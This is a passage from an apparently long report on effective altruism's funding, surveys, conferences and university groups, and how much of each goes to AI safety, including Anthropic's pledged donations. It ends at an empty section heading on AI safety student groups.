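Robinson's statement is right for the movement as a whole. Global health received about twice as much as AI, and it would still be well ahead even if all the money for catastrophic risks had gone to AI. His claim about earlier years is also right. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the largest share of what Tuna and Moskovitz have given so far went to global health.

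But health's lead depends on GiveWell's donors. Without them, health and AI receive nearly equal amounts, and "much more" is no longer true. For Coefficient Giving alone, AI was probably ahead in 2025. Health would have led there only if AI received less than 70 percent of the money for catastrophic risks. Coefficient is the main funder of CEA, which Robinson runs, so his account of the movement's money probably doesn't fit his own organization's main funder.

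Coefficient was responsible for nearly all of the recent growth in AI funding. Outside Coefficient, money for catastrophic risks stayed at about $100 million in 2024 and 2025, and its share fell from 20 to 10 percent as other giving grew. Donors who used neither Coefficient nor GiveWell gave 40 percent to global health and 20 percent each to catastrophic risks and climate change. The movement's shift towards AI in 2025 was therefore mostly Coefficient's decision, and thousands of smaller donors did not make the same change.

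The balance may swing back towards health in 2026. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, calling this a "one-off surge". GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports more than $400 million in grants in the first half of the year and projects about $1 billion for the full year. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically, because staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could use more money later. If GiveWell reaches $1 billion and all other giving stays at its 2025 level, AI's share of grants will fall from about 27 percent to about 20 percent.

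### Anthropic's listing and its promises

All these sums are small beside what Anthropic's owners have promised. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Five days later the shares had fallen below their offer price and the company was worth a little over $1 trillion, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

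The seven founders made their promise in January 2026, according to Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*. They say they will give away 80 percent of their shares. WFTV published an estimate that this portion was worth $112 billion at the offer price, 56 times everything Moore counted in 2025. At a company value of $1 trillion, it would be worth nearer $75 billion.

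Employees can give shares too, and the company adds shares of its own. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that early hires could get a three-to-one match, so an employee who gave shares worth $1 million would direct $4 million to charity. About half the staff take part in matching. More than 60 current and former employees have also taken the 10 percent pledge, according to a Financial Times count reported by Dagens PS.

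In October Anthropic announced a separate Public Benefit Fund, which would hold 5 percent of its shares. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, that would be $75 billion. The board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by half above a starting level that Anthropic has not disclosed. Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledges and the staff programme would together devote about 20 percent of its shares to public purposes.

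Published totals vary widely. Twenty percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $300 billion, but TechCrunch put the combined promises at $156 billion. The figures must be based on different share prices or lists of promises, so both are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

### What is binding, and when money can move

The founders can withdraw their pledges, and the 10 percent pledge has no legal force either. But under American tax law, an employee who has already given shares to a donor-advised fund can't take them back. Many people at technology companies use these funds, which are accounts from which the donor recommends grants over time. The donor doesn't have to pass the gift on to a working charity by any set date.

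Tuna and Moskovitz, who were early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a non-profit vehicle early in 2025, according to Forbes India. They can no longer profit from it personally. The magazine estimated the stake's value at $500 million that November, and the company's value has risen a great deal since then.

The plan for the Public Benefit Fund needed stockholders' approval, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so its independence will depend on rules that Anthropic has yet to publish. The extra shares are at the board's discretion, and there is no public timetable for paying anything out, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

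Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. It suggests uses such as large gifts to non-profits, direct payments to particular groups of people and help for workers whom AI displaces. It plans to keep its AI safety research inside the company. The fund might therefore give nothing to AI safety, and its spending would count as effective altruist money only if the people running it chose causes as effective altruists do.

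Many Anthropic employees' shares are mostly locked until spring 2027. Some employees already have cash, because Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in an offer that opened in February 2026. The listing can have had little effect on the 2026 totals, and large gifts could first change the totals in 2027.

### If a tenth of the pledges were paid

A tenth of the founders' $112 billion is $11.2 billion. The next table adds this to the $2 billion that Moore counted for 2025, of which about $480 million went to AI, according to the estimate above. The table leaves out staff donations and the Public Benefit Fund.

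| Part of the founders' money that goes to AI | AI's share if they pay in one year | AI's share if they pay over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 19% |
| 50% | 46% | 33% |
| 80% | 72% | 44% |

AI's share starts at 24 percent, so it rises only if the founders give more than 24 percent of their donations to AI. Even if its share falls, AI still gets more money. If the founders spread their donations over ten years and give a tenth to AI, AI's yearly total rises from $480 million to about $590 million. The fall in the share price after the listing makes little difference to the percentages, since even $7.5 billion would far exceed a year's existing giving.

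The founders have not said how they will divide the money. Transformer named Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as advisers well placed to direct Anthropic employees' money towards AI safety. Their involvement would raise AI's share, though perhaps not for every kind of AI work. One forum commenter predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", and Transformer said groups such as PauseAI and MIRI were unlikely to get much. Some of the money will go to causes that few effective altruists would count as their own. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

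The AI safety field might also struggle to spend so much. In 2025 Coefficient's technical team divided its $157 million among more than 200 grants, averaging less than $800,000 each. At that size, half of the $11.2 billion would take more than 7,000 grants. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a post by people setting up a public database of projects, warns that AI safety is about to receive billions without enough grantmakers to use the money well. Their first funding round is $1 million.

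Global health can take large sums more easily, because a charity that already distributes nets can often buy more of them. GiveWell's average grant in 2025 was more than $3 million, and its research team has grown from 38 to 79 people in two years. But new money for global health does less good as the best opportunities are filled. GiveWell has already lowered its standard for funding a programme from eight times its cost-effectiveness benchmark to six. Delo reports that the cost of saving one more child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more in the coming years. Berger regards this as good news, because it would mean that donors had already paid for the cheapest ways of saving children.

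## How many effective altruists work on AI or rank it first

Coefficient Giving accounted for most of the money that moved towards AI in 2025, so grant totals are a poor guide to what other effective altruists believe or do for a living. In the movement's latest full survey, in 2024, 35 percent of respondents rated AI a top priority, compared with 30 percent for global health and poverty. Nobody has counted the effective altruists who work on AI, but there are probably at least a couple of hundred.

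### Who answers the EA Survey

Most of the evidence comes from the EA Survey. It began in 2014 as a project of Rethink Charity, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Survey*, and Rethink Priorities now runs it. Of the roughly 3,600 people who answered in 2022, about 29 percent followed a link from the movement's forum and 21 percent followed one from 80,000 Hours. Most of the others came through friends, emails, local groups or the newsletter.

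The routes people take to the survey favour AI. Rethink Charity found that, in the 2019 survey, forum members and people who had come to EA through 80,000 Hours tended to rate AI higher than others did. The survey also reaches deeply involved people more easily than casual ones. The results therefore probably overstate support for AI among everyone who uses EA's ideas, and are more accurate for people near the movement's centre. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* tested how far its results depended on the route people took to the survey, but could not compare its sample with the whole movement, because nobody knows who belongs to it.

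Only 2,078 people answered the survey in 2024, about 40 percent fewer than in 2022. If supporters of global health were more likely than others to stop answering, AI's average rating would have risen without anyone changing their mind. The 2024 ratings are the latest, because there was no full survey in 2025 and Rethink Priorities planned the next one for 2026.

### The ratings from 2015 to 2024

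Respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale from "no resources" to "top priority", and can give several causes the top rating. The table shows the 2024 answers of about 1,850 people, which Ballan summarised for Rethink Priorities in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

| Cause | Rated it a top priority | Rated it a top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
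| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

In 2015 global poverty was the highest-rated cause by a wide margin. Ratings for most causes rose until 2020 and then diverged. Average ratings for climate change and mental health fell to their lowest in 2024, while those for AI and animal welfare kept rising. AI's rating had almost reached global poverty's by 2022 and equalled it in 2024, when animal welfare joined the highest-rated causes for the first time.

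The way researchers ask the question also affects the result. In the 2019 survey, global poverty received more top ratings than any other single cause, and climate change received slightly more than AI. But when respondents had to choose one broad area, 41 percent chose the long-term future, which included AI, pandemics and nuclear war, making it the most popular answer. People can therefore cite the same survey as evidence for or against the claim that EA had turned to existential risk by 2019.

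The rise in AI's rating does not seem to come from a growing belief in longtermism. In 2022, 46 percent of respondents agreed that the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37 percent disagreed. By 2024, average agreement had fallen slightly, while AI's rating had gone up. People who agree with the statement still rate AI higher than people who don't, but some respondents have presumably come to worry about the danger AI poses to people alive now.

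### Why the most involved members favour AI

The EA Survey asks people how engaged they are, on a scale whose highest level mentions helping to lead an EA group or working at an EA organisation. *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) compares people who rated their engagement as considerable or high in the 2022 survey with everyone else. In the more engaged group, 47 percent gave their highest rating only to causes the researchers classed as longtermist, such as AI and biosecurity, and 13 percent only to causes classed as neartermist, such as global poverty and mental health. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26 percent and 31 percent. Engagement was also the strongest predictor of people's priorities in 2024, well ahead of age or gender.

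One explanation is that people arrive wanting to help the poor, hear the arguments about AI and change their minds. The 2019 survey partly supports this. In it, 42 percent of respondents had changed cause, and of the 784 who named their old cause, 57 percent had started with global poverty. Just over half of those who had changed chose the long-term future when they had to pick one area. Highly engaged people were also more likely to have changed cause. But the researchers did not ask directly what people had changed to, and they warned against reading too much into the link with engagement, because their statistical models explained no more than about 15 percent of the differences in people's priorities.

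The other explanation is selective departure. People who care most about global health may find that the movement has less to offer them, and leave. Suppose 60 of 100 newcomers favour global health and 40 favour AI. If 20 of the health supporters change their minds, 60 percent of the group will favour AI. If nobody changes their mind but 33 health supporters leave, 40 of the remaining 67 will favour AI, which is also about 60 percent. A survey of the remaining members would give about the same result in both cases.

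There is also some evidence that people leave over causes. In 2019, disagreement over causes was the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in EA over the previous year. In the 2020 data, cause ratings were more closely linked to engagement than to years in the movement. If members came round to AI gradually, long-standing members should favour it much more than equally engaged newer ones, but the difference was small. Members could still be persuaded to favour AI in their first few months.

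Jobs may also explain part of the gap. Working at an EA organisation counts as high engagement, so someone who already cared about AI would move up the engagement scale by taking a job at one, even if her views hadn't changed.

Following the same people over time would help to separate these explanations. Rethink Priorities can match respondents who log in to an account or give the same email address. It looked for about 3,200 people from the 2022 survey in the 2024 data and could not find 77 percent of them. They may have left EA, ignored the survey or used another address. Rethink Priorities found little difference between left-wing members and centrists in how often they disappeared from the data.

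The same check by cause would be more revealing. If, say, 85 percent of those who put global health first in 2022 had stopped answering the survey, against 70 percent of those who put AI first, the shift toward AI would more likely reflect people leaving than people changing their minds. If both groups had dropped out at the same rate and many of the remaining health supporters now put AI first, persuasion would be the likelier explanation. Researchers would also need to contact some of those who dropped out, because a person can stop answering surveys and still give to malaria charities. Even clear evidence of persuasion would not show whether people had weighed the arguments or deferred to those around them.

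### Members who think AI gets too much attention

Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 398 people how satisfied they were with the EA community. The average score was 6.77 out of 10, slightly below the 6.99 it had measured shortly after FTX collapsed. According to its *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, 304 people gave reasons for dissatisfaction. Among them, 22 percent named how the movement chooses between causes as a very important reason, and 16 percent named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Most of those who named the second reason also named the first. Complaints about leadership, diversity and scandals were about as common.

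Sixteen percent of 304 is about 49 people, or 12 percent of everyone who took the survey. That may understate how common the complaint is in the wider community, because Rethink Priorities recruited mainly by emailing people who had answered before and agreed to be contacted again. Someone who had left because of AI was unlikely to reply. But unhappy people who stayed may have been more likely to answer than contented ones.

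*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports much wider doubts, from a separate survey of about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause. They generally rated AI as less promising than global health or animal welfare. About 35 percent disagreed that the movement's shift towards longtermist causes was a good thing, and about 30 percent agreed. About 45 percent said such causes should not be EA's main focus, and 25 percent said they should. Respondents had expected the community to favour these causes more than it did.

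Rethink Priorities disputed the conclusion on the forum. In its own samples, AI and biosecurity ranked highest both among more than 500 employees of EA organisations and among more than 800 people working directly on a cause. The other, smaller survey asked how promising each cause was, so respondents could call every cause promising. Rethink Priorities asked which should have priority for resources, which forces people to compare. The smaller survey also recruited across more than ten causes, which may have given the minor ones more weight than they have in the movement.

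Rethink Priorities has the better evidence on what people would fund, since its samples are larger and its question is closer to a donor's actual decision. But the smaller survey's question about the shift is also fair, and its answers fit the complaints that Rethink Priorities had recorded. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a person can put AI first and still regret how much of the movement's attention it gets.

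### What leaders would do with the money

Members and leaders of the movement have both answered a question about how to divide its resources among broad areas. The table compares their average answers in 2024. The leaders' figures come from Rethink Priorities' survey of 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting for people who run or fund EA's community organisations.

| Who answered in 2024 | Long-term future, including AI | People alive today | Animals alive today |
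|---|---|---|---|
| All EA Survey respondents | 35.0% | 36.6% | 24.3% |
| Highly engaged respondents | 38.9% | 29.6% | 26.1% |
| Leaders at the forum | 45.2% | 22.6% | 23.8% |

The shares for all respondents are only approximate, because they add up to more than 100 percent once other causes are included. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7 percent to the long-term future and 45.8 percent to people alive today. Leaders would give people alive today half the share that less engaged respondents would, while members and leaders would give nearly the same share to animals.

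Leaders and members are closer on AI alone. Leaders in 2024 would have given it 26.8 percent of the money, and about 600 members who took a smaller survey the previous winter would have given it 23.2 percent of resources. They disagreed mainly over global health, to which members would have given 29.7 percent and leaders 15.7 percent. The leaders had more categories to choose from, including building the EA community, which probably lowered all their figures.

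Leaders had seemed far keener on AI a year earlier. In August 2023, those invited to the forum thought 47 percent of the movement's work should aim to reduce existential risk from AI, 14 percent should help people alive today and 12 percent should help animals. They probably did not change their minds that much in a year. The 2023 question covered the purpose of all the movement's work, so recruiting students who might later work on AI could count towards AI's share. The 2024 question covered money for specific areas and listed community-building separately. When leaders answered a similar question in 2019, AI's share was about the same as in 2024.

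The organisers also changed the guest list for 2024, choosing people with a particular focus on EA's brand and funding, who may have had more reason to defend a broad movement. They were significantly less likely than the 2023 group to agree that EA should promote AI safety more than its other ideas, and on average they leaned slightly against doing so. They agreed most strongly that AI safety work should include many more people who are not effective altruists. Guests had 30 minutes to complete the whole survey, and only 25 answered, so a few different guests could have moved any of these averages by several points.

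### What members do for a living

In the 2024 EA Survey, 28.7 percent of respondents said their main way of doing good was to work full time on an important cause. Another 26.5 percent mainly gave money, and 26 percent were building skills to use later. The share whose main career strategy was earning to give rose from 10.2 percent in 2022 to 15 percent in 2024, so effective altruists have not simply moved from donating to AI research. The published career figures do not show which causes people work on.

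If 28.7 percent of about 2,080 respondents work full time on a cause, that makes about 600 people. If 35 percent of them work on AI, the same as the share who rated it a top priority, that makes roughly 210. The share working on AI may be higher, because people who work full time on a cause tend to be highly engaged, and highly engaged people tend to favour AI. Longterm Wiki summarises a study that put the whole AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, though such counts vary a great deal with the method. On these figures, the survey's respondents would make up about a fifth of the field. If the survey reached only half of the effective altruists who work on AI, the movement's share would be closer to two-fifths.

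That estimate covers AI safety workers who belong to EA now. The number who came to the field through EA is probably larger, since it includes people who read 80,000 Hours as students, took a job at an AI company and no longer answer EA surveys. To measure it, researchers would have to ask the field's workers, including those who reject the EA label, what first led them to AI safety and whether they would have got there anyway.

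80,000 Hours (2026) reports that its headhunting service has helped to place more than 40 people since 2025, and that it ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one recent quarter. Those placements are few compared with the size of the field, and they cover several of the problems 80,000 Hours works on, including AI.

### Job listings and forum posts

80,000 Hours reaches far more people through its job board than through its headhunters. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that the number of AI jobs listed rose throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of the board's AI safety listings. Of those jobs, 43 percent called for research skills, 24 percent for policy, 21 percent for software engineering and 19 percent for information security, with some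 jobs counted under more than one skill. A philosophy graduate who wants to work on AI can therefore look beyond research jobs, though not all the openings are for beginners.

The board's staff choose what to list, so its totals depend on their judgement as well as on how many jobs exist. In July 2026 they removed mid-career and senior jobs outside AI, while slightly widening the range of junior ones because these help people build skills. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that the board had stayed broader than the organisation's other programmes since the 2025 change of strategy. The July changes must have raised AI's share of the listings even if employers were hiring as before, so the rise is not evidence of higher demand for AI workers.

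Forum posts have a similar weakness as evidence. *EA EDA*, an analysis of 2023 posts on the movement's forum, found that AI safety had the most posts of any topic from March onwards. Posts about the community itself drew the most comments. The ranking counts tags, and most posts have several, so a post about recruiting AI researchers at universities could count towards two or three topics. A forum user's later informal count found that about half of the top posts were about AI, while about a third of survey respondents rated it a top priority.

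Posts on the EA Forum are an imperfect measure of what effective altruists think. A few very active people write much of what appears there, and news about AI may have prompted some posts. Much of the technical discussion of AI safety happens on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so the EA Forum misses part of what effective altruists write about AI. Animal welfare's share of forum posts peaked in 2018–19 by one count, but its survey ratings kept rising until it joined the leading causes in 2024.

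## EA Global and EAGx as recruiting grounds for AI safety

Many people in the movement first meet employers and funders at its conferences. CEA runs EA Global in large cities such as London, New York and San Francisco, and helps local organisers put on smaller EAGx conferences around the world. Both are open to people from every cause, and AI safety employers use them to find staff.

### How the conferences work

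People apply to attend, and CEA sets a higher bar for EA Global than for EAGx. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical EA Global attendee as someone starting to take substantial steps because of EA's principles, such as changing career. It describes EAGx attendees as being at an earlier stage, when they have begun to think about how EA might affect their lives. Late in 2024, CEA adjusted its bar to admit people with scarce skills who had not yet engaged deeply with the movement. That probably helps AI safety, which needs security engineers and policy specialists.

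One-to-one meetings are the main activity. Attendees browse each other's profiles on Swapcard, a networking app, and book half-hour slots, many of them before they arrive. Robert Harling's *A reflection on EA Global London 2025* (2025) estimates that the 1,596 people there probably had more than 10,000 meetings that weekend. That is about a dozen per person, since each meeting involves at least two people. There are also talks, workshops and a fair where organisations can speak to possible recruits. When CEA removed one of the stages at its 2024 Boston conference, only a couple of people complained in the feedback survey that there were too few talks.

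Donors pay most of the cost of these conferences. In 2023 a $200 ticket cost the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) about $1,500 to provide, according to its *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023). CEA then raised its prices but kept discounts for students and people on low incomes, and it still gives travel grants. It defends the subsidy by arguing that experienced attendees give more advice than they receive, and that those who gain most from the advice often have little money.

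EAGx conferences are cheaper than EA Global because venues for 200 to 600 people are easier to find, and organisers can often use a university. James Herbert, who led the EAGxAmsterdam team in December 2025, reported a cost of €387 per person, down from €586 the previous year in Utrecht. The Amsterdam team received 906 applications, and 517 people came. CEA keeps EA Global in the movement's main cities partly because the people best able to offer advice or funding are less likely to travel elsewhere. A student may therefore find it easier to get into a regional conference but harder to meet an employer there.

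### From an application to a job

A hypothetical security engineer in Manchester has taken an online course on AI safety and wants to work in the field. She applies to EA Global in London, and CEA admits her and pays her train fare. Two weeks before the conference, she searches its app for people who protect AI models from theft and asks 15 of them to meet. Ten accept. Most of the meetings lead nowhere, but one is with the research manager of a fellowship that trains newcomers. He says that few of his applicants know anything about security and that applications close in three weeks. She applies, passes the same tests as everyone else, and spends three months as a fellow. Her supervisor then recommends her to a research group, which hires her.

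She got both posts on merit, but without the meeting she might not have known about the fellowship or thought she had a chance. If she had met a grantmaker instead, she might have applied for money to spend six months on her own project.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* (2024) describes connections that attendees made at the 2024 San Francisco Bay Area conference. One attendee met the research manager of an AI safety fellowship, applied and became a fellow. Another talked to staff at several AI safety organisations, applied for several jobs and became chief operating officer of a small group that recruits for the field. A law professor met a state legislator, and they began working together on a bill on AI liability.

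Connections made at EA Global can take years to lead to a job opportunity. Angelina Li, who co-wrote the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) report on its growth, volunteered at EA Global in Boston in 2017, and CEA's head of events noted that she had done well. Five years later the head of events invited her to apply for a job, as Li recalled in CEA's *10 years of EA Global* (2025). CEA sends its follow-up survey three or four months after each conference, so the survey would have missed this invitation.

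### Attendance and costs since 2022

CEA's most expensive conference, held in San Francisco in 2022, cost $3.6 million, which implies at least 1,400 attendees at CEA's highest reported cost per person. CEA had booked it before FTX collapsed. After the collapse, CEA saved money by no longer serving dinner on Saturdays and Sundays, hiring less audiovisual equipment and bargaining harder. For the London conference, it cut spending on the venue and catering from $1.7 million in 2023 to $800,000 in 2024, while attendance fell only from about 1,500 to about 1,400. Attendees were slightly more willing to recommend EA Global in 2024 than the year before.

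| Year | CEA's cost per person at EA Global | EAGx conferences | EA Summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,500–2,500, before ticket income | 9 | 0 |
| 2023 | $1,900 | 10 | 0 |
| 2024 | $1,300 | 11 | 3 |
| 2025 | Lower than in 2024 | 10 | 9 |

The costs for 2023 and 2024 are net of what attendees paid. CEA's 2023 account of its spending left out staff salaries and other overheads, which CEA said would add about 25 percent. EA Summits are smaller events that local groups run on a much lower budget.

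In 2024 EA Global had 2,870 attendances by 2,294 different people. In 2025 it drew 2,943 different people, and the London conference that June was the largest EA Global so far. Over the same period the number attending EAGx rose from 2,866 to 3,238. Li and colleagues report this as growth of 20 percent, but it is 13 percent. The largest EAGx is still Boston in 2022, with 935 attendees, according to *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* by Niki Keßeler and the EAGx team (2026). The EAGx team planned 10 EAGx conferences and at least 22 summits for 2026.

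The latest EA Global took place in New York in mid-October 2026, while the Trump administration was attacking the movement. In the Agence France-Presse article that the Khaleej Times published, Robinson cited the conference's attendance as a sign that EA was recovering, but the article did not include a number. The same conference probably drew about 1,000 people in 2025, since 78 attendees took a giving pledge there and CEA says they were 8 percent of the total.

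### How much of the conferences is about AI

CEA's reports on the 2024 and 2025 conferences do not break down attendees or recruiting organisations by cause. EA Global draws engaged members, who lean towards AI, so the share of attendees who consider AI a top priority is probably higher than the 35 percent in the 2024 EA Survey. Existential risk took up about 43 percent of the main-stage programme in 2023, but that figure also includes pandemics and nuclear war.

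CEA published 14 success stories from its 2024 events, and seven were about AI. One was about farmed animals, and none mentioned a job in global health. CEA chose these stories as illustrations, and three of the seven AI stories came from the 2024 Bay Area conference, which it had devoted to global catastrophic risks. Among the 11 stories from other events, four were about AI.

For 2025 CEA opened the Bay Area conference to all causes again. It wanted its events to fit the principles-first policy, and a large majority of the previous year's attendees had said they would have come even without the focus on catastrophic risks. Those answers don't measure how many people working on malaria or farmed animals the theme had kept away, because those people were not there to answer. CEA advertised its New York conference later in 2025 as covering "the full range of causes", according to a copy of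 the event page on Longterm Wiki.

A balanced programme can still help a neglected cause. When Li took over the programme for EA Global, her colleagues wanted more on animal welfare, and she put together a panel on aquatic animals for the 2022 London conference. A speaker from the Shrimp Welfare Project worried that nobody else would mention shrimp if he didn't. An interviewer from the 80,000 Hours podcast contacted the project afterwards, and the project began to attract much more attention.

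But CEA has less control over the meetings, where most of the recruiting happens. Even if it puts a malaria researcher on the main stage, attendees may spend the day talking to AI companies and AI safety groups. The rules on whom to admit and which organisations to invite therefore matter most for recruiting. CEA also runs some events mainly for people who work on catastrophic risks. Its Summit on Existential Security grew from 168 people in 2023 to 213 in 2024, and by August 2025 CEA had a programme lead for AI events.

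### Anthropic in San Francisco

Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for the San Francisco conference in February 2026, over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs combined. Some may not have attended, and 30 people would be only about 3 percent of a conference of 1,000. The difference is still striking because OpenAI is also based in San Francisco.

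The figure drew comment partly because Anthropic's leaders had been playing down their ties to EA, and partly because the company's staff were about to become rich. In the same month, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion and let current and former employees begin selling some of their shares. People at EA charities had been discussing the coming donations since December, when Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio, a biosecurity group, argued that a dollar given now would do more good than one given after Anthropic's money arrived. Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient Giving, advised organisations to expect more attention from journalists and to invest early in "high-integrity conduct". Fundraisers at the conference could have met future donors, and so could researchers whose organisations might one day have to review Anthropic's safety claims. Transformer has an interest in the subject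 because its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

At CEA's average cost for 2024, places for 30 people from Anthropic would take about $39,000 of donors' money, unless the company paid the full price. That is a small sum for a movement that spends hundreds of millions, and donors may care more about whom the three recruiters in Anthropic's group hire. The security engineer from Manchester could as easily have met one of them as the manager of a fellowship. If she had then joined Anthropic, some EAs would have counted it as a success for AI safety, while others would have thought the conference had helped a company build the technology they fear. CEA tracks how many people from its programmes hold "high-impact" jobs, but its growth report does not list the employers that qualify, so donors cannot tell whether Anthropic is one of them.

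### Do the conferences change what people do?

CEA's most regular measure is the number of "connections" attendees make, which it defines as people they would feel comfortable asking for a favour. Attendees reported about 27,000 connections at EA Global in 2024, including 11,500 that they considered impactful. That is about nine per attendance, four of them impactful. Dividing CEA's net costs by these numbers gives about $140 per connection and $325 per impactful one. At EAGx, a connection cost about $65. EA Global could still be better value if its connections are with people who can offer jobs.

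Attendees also tell CEA that EA Global was about six times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. They are judging their own gains just after an enjoyable weekend, and people who expected the conference to be a waste of time did not apply. Some attendees may also feel they ought to justify the money donors spent on them.

Only 5 to 10 percent of attendees answer the follow-up survey about what happened after the conference. For EA Global in 2024, that would be about 140 to 290 replies. Suppose 200 people replied and 40 of them had found a job through the conference. The share among all attendees would be a fifth if those who replied were typical, but 1.4 percent if nobody else had found a job. Attendees with good news are probably more likely to reply, so the true share should be below a fifth, but it is hard to estimate it much more precisely from the survey.

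CEA sometimes asks people how likely a result would have been without the conference. One attendee met a donor in London who gave about $35,000 to the attendee's farmed-animal charity. The attendee put the chance of meeting the donor otherwise at 5 percent. On that estimate, the conference deserves nearly all the credit for the charity's gain. The animals may have gained less, since the donor might otherwise have given the money to a similar charity.

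The best data on careers come from public LinkedIn profiles. Li and colleagues counted about 2,700 people in 2025 who held a high-impact job and had used a CEA programme in the previous three years, up from about 2,250 in 2024. About 30 percent of the increase came from professionals who had such jobs before they first took part. CEA calls the number a proxy and says it does not claim to have caused these career changes. The count also covers all of CEA's programmes, so it cannot isolate the effect of the conferences.

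CEA could use the same LinkedIn data to compare applicants it narrowly admits each year with those it narrowly rejects, since the two groups are probably similar. If 12 of every 100 narrowly admitted applicants had a new job in AI safety two years later, and eight of every 100 narrowly rejected ones did too, the conference would account for about four of the 12. The result would apply only to people near the bar, and some rejected applicants would go to an EAGx instead, which would make the difference look smaller. It would still be better evidence about hiring than attendees' ratings are. CEA acknowledged in February 2026 that it needed better evaluation, and it had just hired a director to lead that work.

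Giving pledges are easier to trace than jobs. In 2025, 151 people took the 10 percent pledge at EA Global and EAGx conferences, and 205 took a trial pledge. Giving What We Can estimates that a full pledge leads to an extra $15,000 for effective charities and values a trial pledge at a tenth of that, so the 2025 pledges would be worth about $2.6 million. That figure also depends on a guess about what people would have given anyway.

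In 2023 a commenter suggested holding cheaper events, since the $2,000 that CEA then spent per attendee could hire a London pub for an evening, with room for perhaps 100 people. A CEA employee replied that both kinds of event could be worthwhile, but that experts will travel to speak to hundreds of people and not to a single room. CEA's online conferences produced about half as many connections per person as in-person ones, at a much lower cost. The project manager for EA Global thought people were much less likely to change career after an online conference, but admitted that CEA had no measure of career changes per dollar.

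### Conferences devoted to AI safety

AI safety now has large conferences of its own. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the 2026 annual meeting of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026). That is about half the attendance of EA Global in London the year before. Technical meetings tend to be smaller. In April 2026, Redwood Research and the non-profit FAR.AI held a two-day conference on AI control for about 200 people. FAR.AI also holds one-day alignment workshops for leading researchers from universities and companies, most recently in Seoul in July, according to FAR.AI's *Past Events*.

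A specialist conference suits people who already work in the field, because almost everyone they meet can follow the details of their research. It can also attract good researchers who dislike EA or have never heard of it. EA Global is better for people who are still choosing a cause, because a student who came to ask about malaria can have lunch with an alignment researcher, and an AI researcher can hear about shrimp welfare. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the 2026 New York conference, told Agence France-Presse that he had found EA's turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" at first and had since decided he was "totally wrong". He did not say whether a conference had changed his mind.

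EA conferences and AI safety conferences are starting to compete for the same recruits. Late in 2026 a new conference, the AI Horizons Forum, invited applications from people in AI safety and from skilled people ready to move into it. It offered some help with travel and aimed to connect attendees with the field's main employers. Its announced speakers included MacAskill, Karnofsky and Amy Labenz, who has directed CEA's events. If employers come to prefer conferences like this one, attendees will find fewer AI jobs through EA Global, and its other causes may get attention more easily.

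## University effective altruism groups and AI safety student groups

Some of the students at EA conferences come from university groups. Li and colleagues explain that CEA asks the groups it mentors to encourage their committed members to apply. Since about 2021, students have also set up groups focused only on AI safety. MacAskill wrote in October 2025 that on campuses these were "often displacing EA groups". They seem to have drawn organisers away from EA groups, and they now have a richer funder, but many leading universities have both kinds of group.

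### What an EA group does

Newcomers usually begin with an introductory course, often called a fellowship, in which a few students meet weekly for about eight weeks to discuss set readings with a more experienced student leading. At Columbia University, the course began with how much charities differ in effectiveness, then moved through animal welfare, extinction risks, longtermism and AI. In the last two weeks students discussed their own views and heard about conferences and retreats. Organisers also meet members one to one and point them towards internships and jobs.

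A student can move along this route quickly. *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a 2023 post on the movement's forum, describes how its author took the Columbia course in his first year. Three months after getting involved, he flew to San Francisco for EA Global and a retreat for people building longtermist groups. He became president of the Columbia group soon after he came home.

CEA gives organisers a mentor for at least three weeks before the semester and pays for things like books and snacks. In *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?*, the CEA Groups Team (2024) reported that it gave 52 groups a total of $122,077 between August 2023 and June 2024, or about $2,300 each. In autumn 2024 it mentored 97 organisers from 66 groups in 25 countries. These counts exclude the 19 groups it turned down and any that didn't apply.

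### What an AI safety group does

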